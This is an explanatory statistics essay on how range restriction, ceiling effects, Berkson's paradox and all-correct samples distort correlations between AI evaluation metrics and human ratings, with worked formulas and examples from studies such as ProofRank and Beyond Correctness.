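If a metric has an r of 0.7 with human ratings, the regression line accounts for 0.49 of the variance in ratings and the scatter around it for 0.51. If the metric's scores follow a bell curve, the scores in the top half have 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, of the full variance, so u, the ratio of the restricted standard deviation to the full one, is 0.60. The line's contribution drops from 0.49 to 0.18, while the scatter still contributes 0.51. The line now accounts for only 26% of the remaining variance, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.51. Keeping only the top tenth lowers u to 0.41 and the correlation to 0.37.

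| r among all outputs | Top half (u = 0.60) | Top quarter (u = 0.49) | Top tenth (u = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Weak correlations shrink almost in proportion to u, while strong ones shrink less. A metric with an r of 0.3 loses more than a third of its correlation in the top half, and one with an r of 0.9 loses about an eighth.

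Direct selection also happens when a system writes several candidates and releases the one with the highest metric score. If the candidates' scores follow the same bell curve for every request, releasing the best of eight gives a u of 0.61. A metric with an r of 0.7 over all the candidates would then have an r of 0.51 among the released outputs, about the same as in the top half.

The formula can give nearly the correct correlation for real scores. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, another American admissions test. The correlation between the two totals was 0.66. Among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, u was 0.51 and the correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.41 from the formula. Among those who also scored above 29 on the ACT, the correlation was 0.25.

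The bell curve is needed only to work out u from the share of outputs kept. Malevergne and Sornette show in *Investigating Extreme Dependences* that the formula holds for any distribution of scores, provided the relation is linear and the scatter does not depend on the score. Removing low scores can therefore raise a correlation if it increases the spread. Suppose 10% of outputs early in training pass a test and score 1, while the rest score 0. If developers discard half of the outputs, all failures, 20% of the remaining outputs score 1. The standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so u is 1.33.

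The assumption of equal scatter is often more doubtful, because people may agree closely that a broken page is bad but disagree about which of two working pages is better. Removing the broken pages then raises the average scatter, and the correlation falls further than the formula predicts.

Cutting both ends of the range also lowers the correlation. *The 20-60-20 Rule* (Jaworski and Pitera, 2015) proves that the bottom 20%, middle 60% and top 20% of a bell curve have almost the same variance, with a u of about 0.47. A metric with an r of 0.7 overall would have an r of about 0.42 within each group. Developers who drop the worst and best fifths of their outputs to concentrate on hard cases therefore lose about as much correlation as if they had kept only the best fifth, although they keep three times as many outputs.

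### What happens to the slope

Selecting outputs by metric score changes the correlation but not the regression slope of human rating on metric score. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for metric scores and 1 point for ratings, and their correlation is 0.7. Each extra metric point goes with an extra 0.07 rating points on average. In the top half by metric score, the correlation falls to 0.51, but the slope is still 0.07. Ratings also still typically fall 0.71 points from the regression line, so predicting ratings from the metric gives errors of the same size in both samples.

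Selecting on the human rating does change this slope. If developers keep the half of the outputs that people rated highest, r again falls to 0.51, because the same formula applies whichever score they select on. But the slope of rating on metric score also falls, to 0.037, about half its former value. The slope of metric score on rating, which is the average change in metric score for each extra rating point, stays the same.

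A developer who knows that outputs were selected by their metric scores can therefore compare slopes between a broad sample and a narrow one. If the slopes match and only the correlation has dropped, the metric is probably working as before. A narrow range makes the slope harder to estimate, so the comparison needs more data. For the same precision, a sample from the top half needs almost three times as many outputs as an unselected sample, and one from the top tenth needs about six times as many.

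### Selection on a third variable

Developers rarely choose a validation sample by metric score or human rating alone. They may use outputs from a late checkpoint, outputs from models that reached a leaderboard, or answers that passed a filter. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats keeping only correct answers as selection on a separate variable. In psychology, too, Le and Schmidt's *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* describes range restriction as almost always indirect.

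Let Z be the variable used for selection, a its correlation with the metric scores, and b its correlation with the human ratings. Let k be the share of Z's variance that selection removes, which is 1 − u² when u refers to Z. With linear relations and equal scatter,

restricted r = (r − kab) / √[(1 − ka²)(1 − kb²)]

The term kab in the numerator is the covariance between metric scores and ratings that was lost when selection reduced the variation in Z. It is large when Z is closely related to both and the selection is strict. The two factors in the denominator are the variances that remain in the metric scores and in the ratings. If Z is the metric score itself, a is 1, b is r, and the formula becomes the one for direct restriction.

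In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) compare the two kinds of selection when all three correlations are 0.50. Keeping the top half by X reduces the correlation between X and Y to 0.33, while keeping the top half by Z reduces it only to 0.41. In the second case, the spread of the metric scores would be a poor guide to this loss, because their standard deviation falls by just 8%. With a u of 0.92, the direct formula would predict a correlation of 0.47 rather than 0.41.

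The effect of selecting cases on Z depends on how Z relates to the human ratings as well as to the metric. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of the same online textbook, simulated a correlation of 0.50 between X and Y and a Z that correlated at 0.80 with X. Removing cases more than half a standard deviation below the average of Z reduced the correlation between X and Y to 0.42 when Z was related to Y only through X, and to 0.25 when Z also correlated at 0.80 with Y.

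A metric and a panel of raters can agree only because their scores both depend on a third variable, Z. Suppose Z is model strength, and both give higher scores to outputs from stronger models but are otherwise unrelated. If model strength correlates at 0.71 with each set of scores, the two sets correlate at 0.50 over all outputs. This correlation falls to 0.27 in the half of outputs that come from the stronger models, and to zero among outputs from models of equal strength.

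Indirect selection can also raise a correlation. If a metric gives higher scores to long answers and people dislike them, differences in length lower the correlation between scores and ratings. Suppose this correlation is 0.30, and length correlates at 0.50 with metric scores and −0.50 with ratings. Among the longer half of the answers, the correlation between scores and ratings rises to 0.55 because the answers differ less in length. The metric is still biased towards long answers, and the correlation would fall again if lengths varied more.

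### From natural selection to pilot training

Karl Pearson published the first formulas for these effects in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection changes the correlations between an animal's organs. In their referee's reports for the Royal Society, William Thomas Blanford (1902) admitted to being more puzzled than enlightened, and James Whitbread Lee Glaisher (1902) thought that simpler mathematics would have been enough. Alexander Aitken in 1934 and Derrick Lawley in 1943 extended the formulas to any number of variables. During the Second World War, American military psychologists avoided the problem with an experiment in which 1,143 enlistees went to pilot training regardless of their test scores, according to SIOP, a professional body for organizational psychologists. Normally, 42% of them would have been excluded. Robert Thorndike, who as an army major wrote the official chapter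 on an experimental group of this kind, published three equations in 1949 for correcting restricted correlations. They reverse the formulas above to obtain the full correlation from the restricted one. Psychologists still call the equation for direct restriction Case II and the one for selection on a third variable Case III.

### Selection on a sum of both scores

The largest distortions occur when selection depends on both correlated scores. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) gives the example of a college that admits people for either athletic or academic ability. Suppose half of the applicants are good athletes, half are good students, and the two abilities are unrelated. If the college admits everyone with at least one ability, a third of those admitted are only good athletes, a third are only good students, and a third are both. Among those admitted, all of the poor students are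 good athletes, but only half of the good students are. The correlation between the two abilities is zero among applicants and −0.5 among those admitted.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after the Mayo Clinic physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) traces the idea back to a 1921 paper by the geneticist Sewall Wright. The negative correlation does not mean that one ability harms the other, so an admitted athlete who stopped training would not become a better student.

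The way a validation sample was selected can lower the correlation between a metric and human ratings. Suppose a developer has people rate a set of outputs, scores the same outputs with a metric, adds the two results, and stores the outputs with the highest totals as good examples. An output that scored low on one measure can enter this collection only if it scored very high on the other. If another team later uses the collection to validate the metric, they will find much less agreement than there was among all the outputs.

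The formula for indirect restriction gives the size of the effect. If Z is the sum of the two standardized scores, its correlations with them, a and b, both equal √[(1 + r)/2], which is at least about 0.71 when r is not negative. When r is zero, keeping the top half by total score produces a correlation of −0.47. When r is 0.7, the correlation falls to 0.35 in the top half and about zero in the top tenth. The correlation can change sign only if ab is larger than r, which is always true for a sum unless r is 1.

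Sackett and colleagues simulated several selection rules with 1,000 cases and an original correlation of 0.50 between scores A and B. Every rule kept half of the cases.

| How the half was selected | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|
| By a third variable that correlates at 0.50 with both | 0.42 |
| By A, then by B, removing a quarter of the cases each time | 0.35 |
| By A alone | 0.33 |
| By 10A + B | 0.25 |
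| By 3A + B | 0.13 |
| By A + B | 0.05 |

Selecting on the sum of two scores distorts their correlation most when both scores have equal weight. Two separate cut-offs distort it far less, because a very high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on the other. With a sum, stricter selection increases the distortion. When only the top 30% are selected, the correlation becomes negative. Sackett and colleagues give a value of −0.148, although their formula and inputs yield −0.11.

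The effect also appears in real data. In Belgium, about 30% of applicants to medical and dental schools passed an admission process that combined four assessments, including a science test and a test of general cognitive ability. Among the 1,787 people who passed and enrolled, the two tests had a correlation of only 0.13. Correcting for this selection process raised the estimate to 0.46. Assuming direct selection on the cognitive test would have raised it only to 0.16, so an accurate correction depends on knowing how people were selected as well as how much the scores narrowed.

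Evidence from hiring studies is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The average correlation between ability tests and interview scores was 0.19 in studies where employers could not have selected people on both measures, and 0.13 in studies where they had or might have done so. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, including the jobs involved, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

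### Samples that contain only extremes

A sample can also vary more than the population of interest, which is called range enhancement. In that case u is greater than 1, and the direct formula still applies. With an r of 0.5 and a u of 1.5, the correlation in the sample is 0.65. Keeping only the top and bottom fifths of the metric scores has almost exactly this effect.

Validation samples can gain extra range even when nobody has discarded the middle scores. Suppose a metric has an r of 0.5 with human ratings among one model's outputs. A developer adds an equal number of outputs from a second model, whose average metric score is two standard deviations higher. If the ratings of both models follow the same regression line, the variance of the metric scores doubles, u becomes 1.41, and r rises to 0.63. Adding deliberately damaged outputs has a similar effect. The higher r overstates how well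 the metric ranks outputs within either model.

Malevergne and Sornette show that as more of a bell curve is cut away, the correlation approaches 0 if only the highest scores remain and 1 if both the highest and the lowest remain, even though the underlying relation stays the same. With both extremes, a high correlation only requires the metric to put each output in the right group, because the gap between the groups eventually becomes much larger than the scatter.

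Stock analysts often conclude that shares become more closely linked during large price movements. Malevergne and Sornette found that the correlation between Disney's shares and the S&P 500 index changed when they looked only at days with large movements in the index. A model with a single fixed line and independent scatter reproduced this pattern, so the link itself need not have changed. The same model failed badly for Pepsico. A change in spread may therefore explain a change in correlation, but this has to be checked by comparing the actual correlation with the one that a fixed relation would predict.

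### Why ranks give no protection

A restricted range can change rank correlations such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. They ignore the distances between scores, so rescaling that preserves order does not affect them. Selection can, because it removes the pairs of outputs that were far apart and easy to order. Ranking the remaining outputs again spaces their ranks evenly from 1 to n but does not bring those pairs back.

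Statisticians examined this question in the 1960s for the bivariate normal distribution, in which both scores follow bell curves and have a linear relation. *Correlation in a Singly Truncated Bivariate Normal Distribution* (Aitkin, 1964) includes a table linking Pearson's r after a cut on one score to its value before the cut. A second part, *Correlation in a singly truncated bivariate normal distribution II. Rank correlation* (1965), covers ranks. Hume's doctoral thesis, *Rank correlation in a singly truncated bivariate normal distribution* (1966), which Aitkin supervised, covers Spearman's and Kendall's statistics.

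Jaworski and Pitera give formulas for rho and tau in any slice of such a distribution when the original correlation is weak. Keeping only the top half multiplies both by about 0.59 and Pearson's r by 0.60, so the rank correlations shrink slightly more.

For Kendall's tau in the top half, there is also an exact result at any strength of correlation. Take two outputs at random. Both are in the top half, and the metric and the raters order them the same way, if three things are true: the output with the lower metric score is above the median, the other has a higher metric score, and people also prefer that other output. With bell curves, this amounts to the probability that three correlated normal variables are all positive, which has a known formula. Working it through gives

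tau in the top half = (4/π) [arcsin(r) − arcsin(r/√2)]

The table compares this with Pearson's r. Each cell shows the value for all outputs and then the value for the top half of outputs by metric score.

| Pearson's r | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 60% → 56% |
| 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 67% → 60% |
| 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.33 | 75% → 66% |
| 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.71 → 0.55 | 86% → 77% |

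Tau loses a larger proportion of its value than r in every row. For a metric with an r of 0.7, tau falls by a third and r by just over a quarter. Pairwise accuracy falls by a smaller proportion because guessing would put half of all pairs in the right order. Selection reduces it from 75% to 66%, which is a drop from 25 points above chance to 16.

Rho still changes with the cut-off when each output keeps its rank from the full population. Malevergne and Sornette found this by calculating that version of rho numerically for a fixed underlying relation.

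### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when many outputs receive the highest possible score, so the scores cannot distinguish between them. Unlike range restriction, it does not remove any outputs from the sample.

Suppose that, if a judge's scale had no upper limit, its scores and human ratings would both follow bell curves and have a correlation (r) of 0.7. If half of the outputs reach the top of the judge's scale, r falls to 0.60. If 90% reach it, r falls to 0.36. The early judge instructions in *CogEvol* roughly match the second case, since 91% of one model's pages received the maximum score for scientific correctness. The calculation is the same if the human ratings have the ceiling instead.

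This problem also affects rank correlations. *Bias reduction for nonparametric correlation coefficients under the bivariate normal copula assumption* (Nie, Chu and Korostyshevskiy, 2008) derives the bias in Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau when a measurement has a lower limit, such as the smallest amount of a chemical that an instrument can detect. A ceiling is the same kind of limit at the top of the scale.

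Rating ceilings and selection are especially harmful together. When half of the outputs have the maximum rating, the correlation in the full sample is still 0.60, because the metric can separate the lower-rated half from the rest and rank the outputs in that half. If developers keep only the half that people rated highest, the correlation is undefined because all the remaining ratings are the same.

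### Ratings become less reliable

Range restriction also makes human ratings less reliable, although the raters are as careful as before. If ratings have a variance of 1 and errors contribute 0.2, the reliability is 0.8. If the outputs become more alike and the total variance falls to 0.36, the errors still contribute 0.2, which is now more than half. The reliability is only 0.44. In general,

restricted reliability = 1 − (1 − full reliability) / u²

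where u refers to the ratings. In this example, the highest correlation that a perfect metric could expect with the ratings falls from 0.89 to 0.67. At a u of 0.45 the reliability would reach zero, because errors would account for all the remaining variation.

The formula assumes that selection does not affect the errors. This assumption is reasonable when the outputs are more alike because they come from a better model. It is less accurate when developers select outputs by their ratings, since some outputs pass the cut-off only because an error raised their rating.

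This difference affects how far the correlation falls. Suppose a metric has an r of 0.7 with ratings whose reliability is 0.8. If developers keep the half of the outputs with the highest ratings, u is 0.60 and r is 0.51, as before. If the ratings narrow by the same amount because true quality has become more uniform, r falls to 0.33. The variance of the ratings still falls from 1 to 0.36, but the whole reduction comes from the 0.8 that reflected real differences in quality, leaving 0.16. The standard deviation of true quality therefore falls by 55%, while that of the ratings falls by 40%. Le and Schmidt make the same point about personnel tests: when selection works through people's true ability, that ability narrows more than their test scores do, so the direct formula understates the effect of the restriction.

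These formulas can help explain the drop in Cumlin's speech data, where the metric's correlation with human ratings, adjusted for rating noise, was 0.92 for all clips and 0.76 for clean recordings. Rating noise limits the unadjusted correlation to 0.95 for all clips and 0.82 for clean ones, which corresponds to reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.67. If rating errors were equally large in both groups, u was about 0.55 for the ratings of clean clips and about 0.47 for their true quality. A u of 0.47 would reduce the correlation from 0.92 to about 0.73, close to the 0.76 for clean clips. The metric may therefore be just as accurate on clean recordings as on the others, and its correlation may be lower because clean recordings differ less in quality.

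## Samples in which every output is correct

In the eight-answer example, the correlation between the metric's ranking and the human ranking is 0.83 by rho and 0.64 by tau. If a developer keeps only the correct answers, E to H, both fall to exactly 0. From worst to best, the person ranks these answers E, F, G, H, and the metric ranks them F, H, E, G. The metric puts three of the six pairs in the right order, the same as guessing would on average.

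All-correct samples are common. Researchers who compare the quality of proofs or computer programs often discard the wrong ones first, and late in a successful training run there may be few wrong ones left. If a metric agrees less with human judgement on such a sample, it could be useless for correct outputs, but the drop could also have other causes.

### Why the correlation falls

The metric may work as well as before, but over a narrower range. The standard deviation of human ranks 5 to 8 is 0.49 times that of ranks 1 to 8. With this ratio as u, the formula for direct restriction lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.59, so the narrower range would explain only part of the fall.

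Alternatively, the metric may detect only correctness. It would then place every correct answer above every incorrect one and order the answers within each group at random. Over all eight answers, its average rho would be 0.76 and its average tau 0.57, not far below the actual values. Among the correct answers alone, both averages would be 0. A metric can therefore have a high overall correlation without any ability to rank correct answers.

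Keeping only correct answers could also have created the disagreement, through Berkson's paradox. Suppose an answer can reach the right result through a clever idea or through thorough calculation, so that correct answers lacking one tend to have the other. If thorough answers score higher on the metric and people prefer clever ones, high metric scores will tend to go with low human ratings among the correct answers.

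Four answers are too few to show which explanation is right. Fisher's method gives the rho of 0 a 95% confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.96, and its formula for tau divides by zero for a sample of four. If the true correlation among correct answers were 0.59 and both scores followed bell curves, about one in seven samples of four answers would still have a Pearson correlation of zero or less. Conversely, a metric that scored answers at random would rank all four perfectly once in 24 attempts on average.

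With a few hundred answers, a developer could tell the explanations apart:

- If only the range has narrowed, the slope of metric score on human rating should be about the same among correct answers as in the whole sample.
- If the metric detects only correctness, that slope should be close to zero among the correct answers and also among the incorrect ones. In the example, rho among the incorrect answers, A to D, is 0.6. This counts against pure correctness detection, but it also rests on four answers.
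- If the selection is responsible, the correlation should change when the selection does, for example when the developer compares only answers to problems that almost every model solved.

Trying several metrics on the same outputs also helps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, introduced a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the instructions. They kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. On average, four reward models that output only a score chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time and 14 LLM judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached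 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

One metric detected the differences that people saw, so the near-chance results reflect weaknesses in the other metrics and not just a lack of variation in the sample. Two other reward models that write out their reasoning scored only 50% to 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain that metric's success. The researchers also contrast the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models achieve on an older benchmark of mostly objective tasks, but that gap overstates the effect of removing errors because the tasks changed as well. Two of the four simpler reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out would change the average by less than a percentage point.

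A developer should also check that people's judgements still agree when every output is correct. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of program repairs without knowing which model had written them. Both repairs in each pair passed all the available tests. The annotators agreed 84% of the time on which was easier to review, so noisy ratings would be a poor explanation for a metric's failure on this sample. Metrics can disagree on such samples. For one pair, a metric that counts edits ranked the smaller repair higher, while CodeBLEU, an overlap metric for code, ranked the larger rewrite higher.

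### Calculating the correct-only correlation

When a sample contains both correct and incorrect outputs, simple algebra separates the part of the correlation that comes from correctness. Let C be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Let a be the correlation of C with the metric scores, b its correlation with the human ratings, and r the overall correlation between scores and ratings. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, their covariance is r, and it has two parts:

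r = ab + average covariance within the two groups

The product ab comes from the difference between the groups' average scores. In the same way, the difference between groups accounts for a² of the variance in metric scores and b² of the variance in ratings. Removing these parts leaves

correct-only r = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

This is the partial correlation between metric scores and ratings with correctness held fixed. The same formula gives the correlation under indirect restriction when selection removes all variation in the third variable.

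Suppose correctness correlates at 0.6 with the metric and at 0.7 with the human ratings, so the product ab is 0.42. If the overall correlation between the metric and the ratings is 0.6, the correlation among the correct outputs is 0.18/0.57, or 0.32. If the overall correlation is 0.3, it becomes −0.12/0.57, or −0.21. An overall correlation of 0.42 would become zero, because correctness would account for all of it.

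The overall correlation also depends on how many outputs are correct. The table shows these two metrics as the share of correct outputs rises from half to all, while the gap between the groups' average scores and the scatter within each group stay the same.

| Share of outputs that are correct | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
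| 99% | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| 100% | 0.32 | −0.21 |

A change in the mix of outputs alone could lower the second metric's correlation from 0.30 to 0.04 as a model improves, and a developer might mistakenly think that training had broken the metric.

The effect is small when correctness has little to do with quality. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked models to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, and the quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right. When b is close to zero, the formula leaves a correlation almost unchanged or raises it slightly. The study's three LLM judges had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score, and restricting the sample to correct predictions would probably not have changed those figures much.

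### When the groups have different scatter

The formula gives the correct-only correlation if scores and ratings vary in the same way within both groups. *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation* (Otneim and Tjøstheim, 2019) cites a theorem by Baba, Shibata and Sibuya that a partial covariance matrix equals the covariance matrix at every fixed value of the third variable only if the averages of the other variables change linearly with it and their scatter stays the same. Correctness has only two values, and a straight line always fits two averages, so only the condition on scatter can fail.

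In the eight-answer example, the partial correlation between the two rankings, controlling for correctness, describes neither the correct nor the incorrect answers. Correctness correlates at 0.87 with both rankings, and the partial correlation is 0.30, which is the average of 0 among the correct answers and 0.6 among the incorrect ones.

Grading schemes can also make the scatter unequal. Suppose half of the outputs are correct and raters give every incorrect one a zero, while the metric's scores vary equally in both groups. All the variation in ratings within groups then comes from the correct outputs. With the first metric's correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the correct-only correlation is 0.45 instead of 0.32. A developer who has the individual scores should therefore calculate the correlation for correct outputs directly. The formula is mainly useful when a paper reports only the three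 correlations.

### What a negative value means

The second metric's correlation of −0.21 can arise in two ways. If raters mark down wrong answers and the metric includes a check for them, correctness raises both scores. The overall correlation of 0.30 then comes from correctness, and the negative correlation reflects a real conflict between the metric and the raters over everything else, such as length. But if correctness results from the qualities that the metric and the raters reward, as with thoroughness and cleverness, selecting only correct outputs may have produced the negative correlation.

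The right change depends on which case applies. In the first, the metric needs a better way to judge correct answers. In the second, thoroughness and cleverness may be unrelated or even go together across all answers, and penalizing thoroughness could produce more errors. In either case, a developer who uses this metric to choose among correct answers will tend to pick the ones people like less.

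### Why an all-correct sample cannot reveal the full correlation

A developer who has only correct outputs might want to work backwards to the correlation over all outputs. Rearranging the formula gives

overall r = ab + (correct-only r) × √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

The sample provides the correct-only value but says nothing about a or b, since correctness doesn't vary in it. A correct-only correlation of 0.32 is compatible with very different overall values:

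- 0.60 if a is 0.6 and b is 0.7
- 0.87 if both are 0.9
- about zero if a is −0.3 and b is 0.7, meaning that the metric tends to give incorrect outputs higher scores

Adding correct outputs makes the 0.32 more precise but doesn't narrow these possibilities. To narrow them, the developer needs some incorrect outputs with metric scores and human ratings, or estimates of a and b from a comparable study. A negative a occurs in practice with metrics of mathematical style.

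### ProofRank: comparing only correct proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark that measures qualities of mathematical proofs other than correctness. Thirteen models wrote solutions to 382 competition problems with known final answers. Three of the five metrics describe individual proofs. Conciseness depends on how much text a language model can remove without changing the argument. For the other two, an LLM judge compares two proofs of the same problem, choosing the one with less heavy calculation for computational ease and the one that is easier to follow for cognitive simplicity. The remaining metrics measure how varied a model's approaches are and whether it can use a requested technique. The researchers combine the comparisons into chess-style ratings for the models.

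ProofRank compares two proofs only if both are correct. The researchers had found that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they cannot solve a problem, and counting these proofs would raise the quality ratings of weak models. To test the restriction, they repeated the analysis for four of the metrics with all solutions included. The five most accurate models lost rating points in 18 of 20 model-metric pairs, and the other eight gained in 26 of 32.

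In the published ratings, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its rating for cognitive simplicity is 0.22 when only correct proofs are included and −0.77 when all proofs are included. For computational ease, the correlations are 0.25 and −0.27. The simplest-looking proofs were often simple because they were wrong, so a developer who included incorrect proofs could mistakenly conclude that more accurate models write proofs that are harder to follow. These correlations compare automatic measures of models, so they do not show how well any of the metrics matches human judgement.

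The filter leaves weak models with fewer proofs, mostly of easy problems. If easy problems have shorter proofs, a weak model could seem concise only because of the problems it solved. Comparing only proofs of the same problem removes most of this advantage. As a further check, the researchers recalculated the ratings using only the 131 problems that at least 9 of the 13 models had solved. Rank correlations with the original ratings were between 0.956 and 0.995 for the five metrics.

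Some of that stability is expected because the 131 problems already had a large influence on the original ratings. A problem that nine models solved provides at least 36 pairs of models to compare, while one that eight or fewer solved provides at most 28. The check is still good evidence that differences in difficulty do not drive the model rankings. It cannot show whether the metrics agree with people, because both sets of ratings use the same metrics.

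The filter also misjudged 13 of 200 randomly chosen solutions, and 10 of those errors were incomplete proofs that it accepted. If solutions in this sample passed at the models' average rate of 54%, about 9% of the accepted proofs were incomplete. These errors could matter because an incomplete proof may look concise. When the researchers required only a correct final answer, without checking completeness, 50 of 52 rating changes went in the same direction as with no filter, though most were smaller.

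### How well ProofRank's metrics match people

Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of solutions. The study collected 112 judgements for each quality. It scored agreement between two people as 100% if they had the same preference, 0% if they had opposite preferences, and 50% if only one had a preference.

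| Quality | Agreement among the researchers | ProofRank's metric | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.9% | 42.3% (raw length) |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 82.1% | 66.7% (scores from 0 to 10) |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 85.3% | 66.1% (scores from 0 to 10) |

The judges for computational ease and cognitive simplicity did much better comparing two proofs directly than scoring each proof separately. They also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Two correct proofs can therefore differ enough for people and a metric to rank them consistently.

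Conciseness is harder to interpret because the annotators agreed with one another only 57.6% of the time, slightly less than the metric's 59.9% agreement with them. They said the solutions were often wordy in different ways, so their choices depended on which redundant parts they had noticed. If their errors were independent and there were no ties, a perfect measure would agree with an annotator only about 69% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the metric would be correct on about three in four pairs.

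That estimate is very rough, because with about 100 judgements each percentage has a margin of error of around 10 points. ProofRank's metric may be only slightly better than chance, and raw length may be no worse than chance. The annotators also said afterwards that they had often tried to approximate the metric's definition of conciseness, which could have raised their agreement with it. The outside annotator agreed with the researchers on conciseness 59.1% of the time, which gives no sign that the researchers' figure was inflated, but that annotator judged only 22 pairs for each quality, too few to rule out inflation.

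A metric can match people's judgements of a named quality without measuring how good a proof is. For most of their metrics, Petrov and colleagues treat neither higher nor lower scores as better, because a beginner may want the details that an expert finds tedious. In the human judgements, computational ease correlated with elegance at 0.51, and conciseness was almost unrelated to the other qualities. A developer who trained a model for conciseness would therefore need separate evidence that readers wanted shorter proofs.

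### Reward models and legible reasoning

A second study from 2026, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), shows a correlation shrinking when the sample is restricted to commonly solved problems. The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its final answer, from 12 models working on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. They gave the beginnings of correct traces to two much smaller models and asked them to finish the problems. A trace's score is how often the small models succeeded, averaged over beginnings of different lengths.

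The researchers then compared this measure with the scores of two reward models, using averages for each of the 12 models on each of the three sets of problems. The correlations were −0.26 and −0.30 when the reward scores came from all traces, but −0.08 and −0.09 when they came only from the 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy explained the original correlations. More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weaker models (a correlation of −0.39), and reward models presumably gave higher scores to correct traces.

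This explanation is plausible. By the partial correlation formula, if reward scores correlated at about 0.56 with accuracy, holding accuracy fixed would alone move a correlation from −0.28 to −0.08. But each correlation uses only 36 points, and neither value differs from zero at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for −0.28 runs from −0.56 to 0.06 even if the points are independent, which they aren't, since the same 12 models appear three times. The restriction also removed hard problems as well as wrong answers, and either could have contributed to the change.

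A second measure is how evenly the small models' first successes are spread along the traces. It is low if a trace reveals the answer at one point. When the sample was restricted to correct outputs, one reward model's correlation with this measure barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.44, while the other's fell from 0.46 to 0.20. The reward models' scores therefore seem to depend on something besides correctness, even though they hardly correlate with the main measure.

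The researchers judged traces by how well weaker models succeeded with them, not by human ratings. They chose this standard because weak models may have to monitor or learn from stronger ones. The same concern motivates work on prover–verifier games, in which a weak model learns to check a stronger one's answers. The researchers note that people may find different traces legible. The near-zero correlations are therefore evidence about whether reward models predict usefulness to small models. A reward model could fail to predict that and still predict which explanations people prefer.

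### Which correlation is the right one

The more relevant correlation depends on the target population, meaning the outputs on which developers will use the metric. If something else already removes or penalizes incorrect outputs, it is the correlation among correct outputs, but if the metric has to detect incorrect outputs, it is the overall correlation.

This example compares three metrics on a sample in which half of the outputs are correct and correctness correlates at 0.7 with human ratings. One metric measures only whether an output is correct, another is the first metric from the earlier example, and the third measures style regardless of correctness.

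| Metric | Correlation with correctness | Correlation over all outputs | Correlation among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | 1.00 | 0.70 | undefined |
| Mixed metric | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Style judge | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

A developer who chose the metric with the highest overall correlation would pick the correctness check, which doesn't help rank correct outputs. The style judge has the highest correlation on correct outputs alone, but if the developer used only that judge to select outputs for release, half of the top-scoring 10% would be incorrect. With the mixed metric, about 4% would be incorrect, assuming that scores within each group follow a bell curve.

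Some training methods use the quality metric only to rank correct responses, which is the ability that the correct-only correlation measures. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, a separate verifier checks the final answer. An incorrect response receives a reward of 0, while a correct one receives between 0.9 and 1, depending on flaws in how it is written. The quality score's agreement with people over a mixed sample would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on training.

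The correct-only comparison becomes more important as a model improves. *Residual Advantage* (2026) uses a reward that depends on correctness and, for long responses, on length. As in *CogEvol*, the model learns from differences between responses to the same problem, so if all eight responses in a group are correct, their rewards can differ only because of length. A quality score added to such a reward would have its clearest influence in these groups, where the overall correlation is least informative.

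*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a verifier to separate correct responses from incorrect ones and a reward model to rank the responses within each group. To support this design, the researchers measured how often the reward model scored a correct response above an incorrect one. The average was 79% and the median 92%. This is good evidence that the reward model can recognize correct responses, but the verifier already does that. The figures don't show whether the reward model ranks two correct responses as people would.

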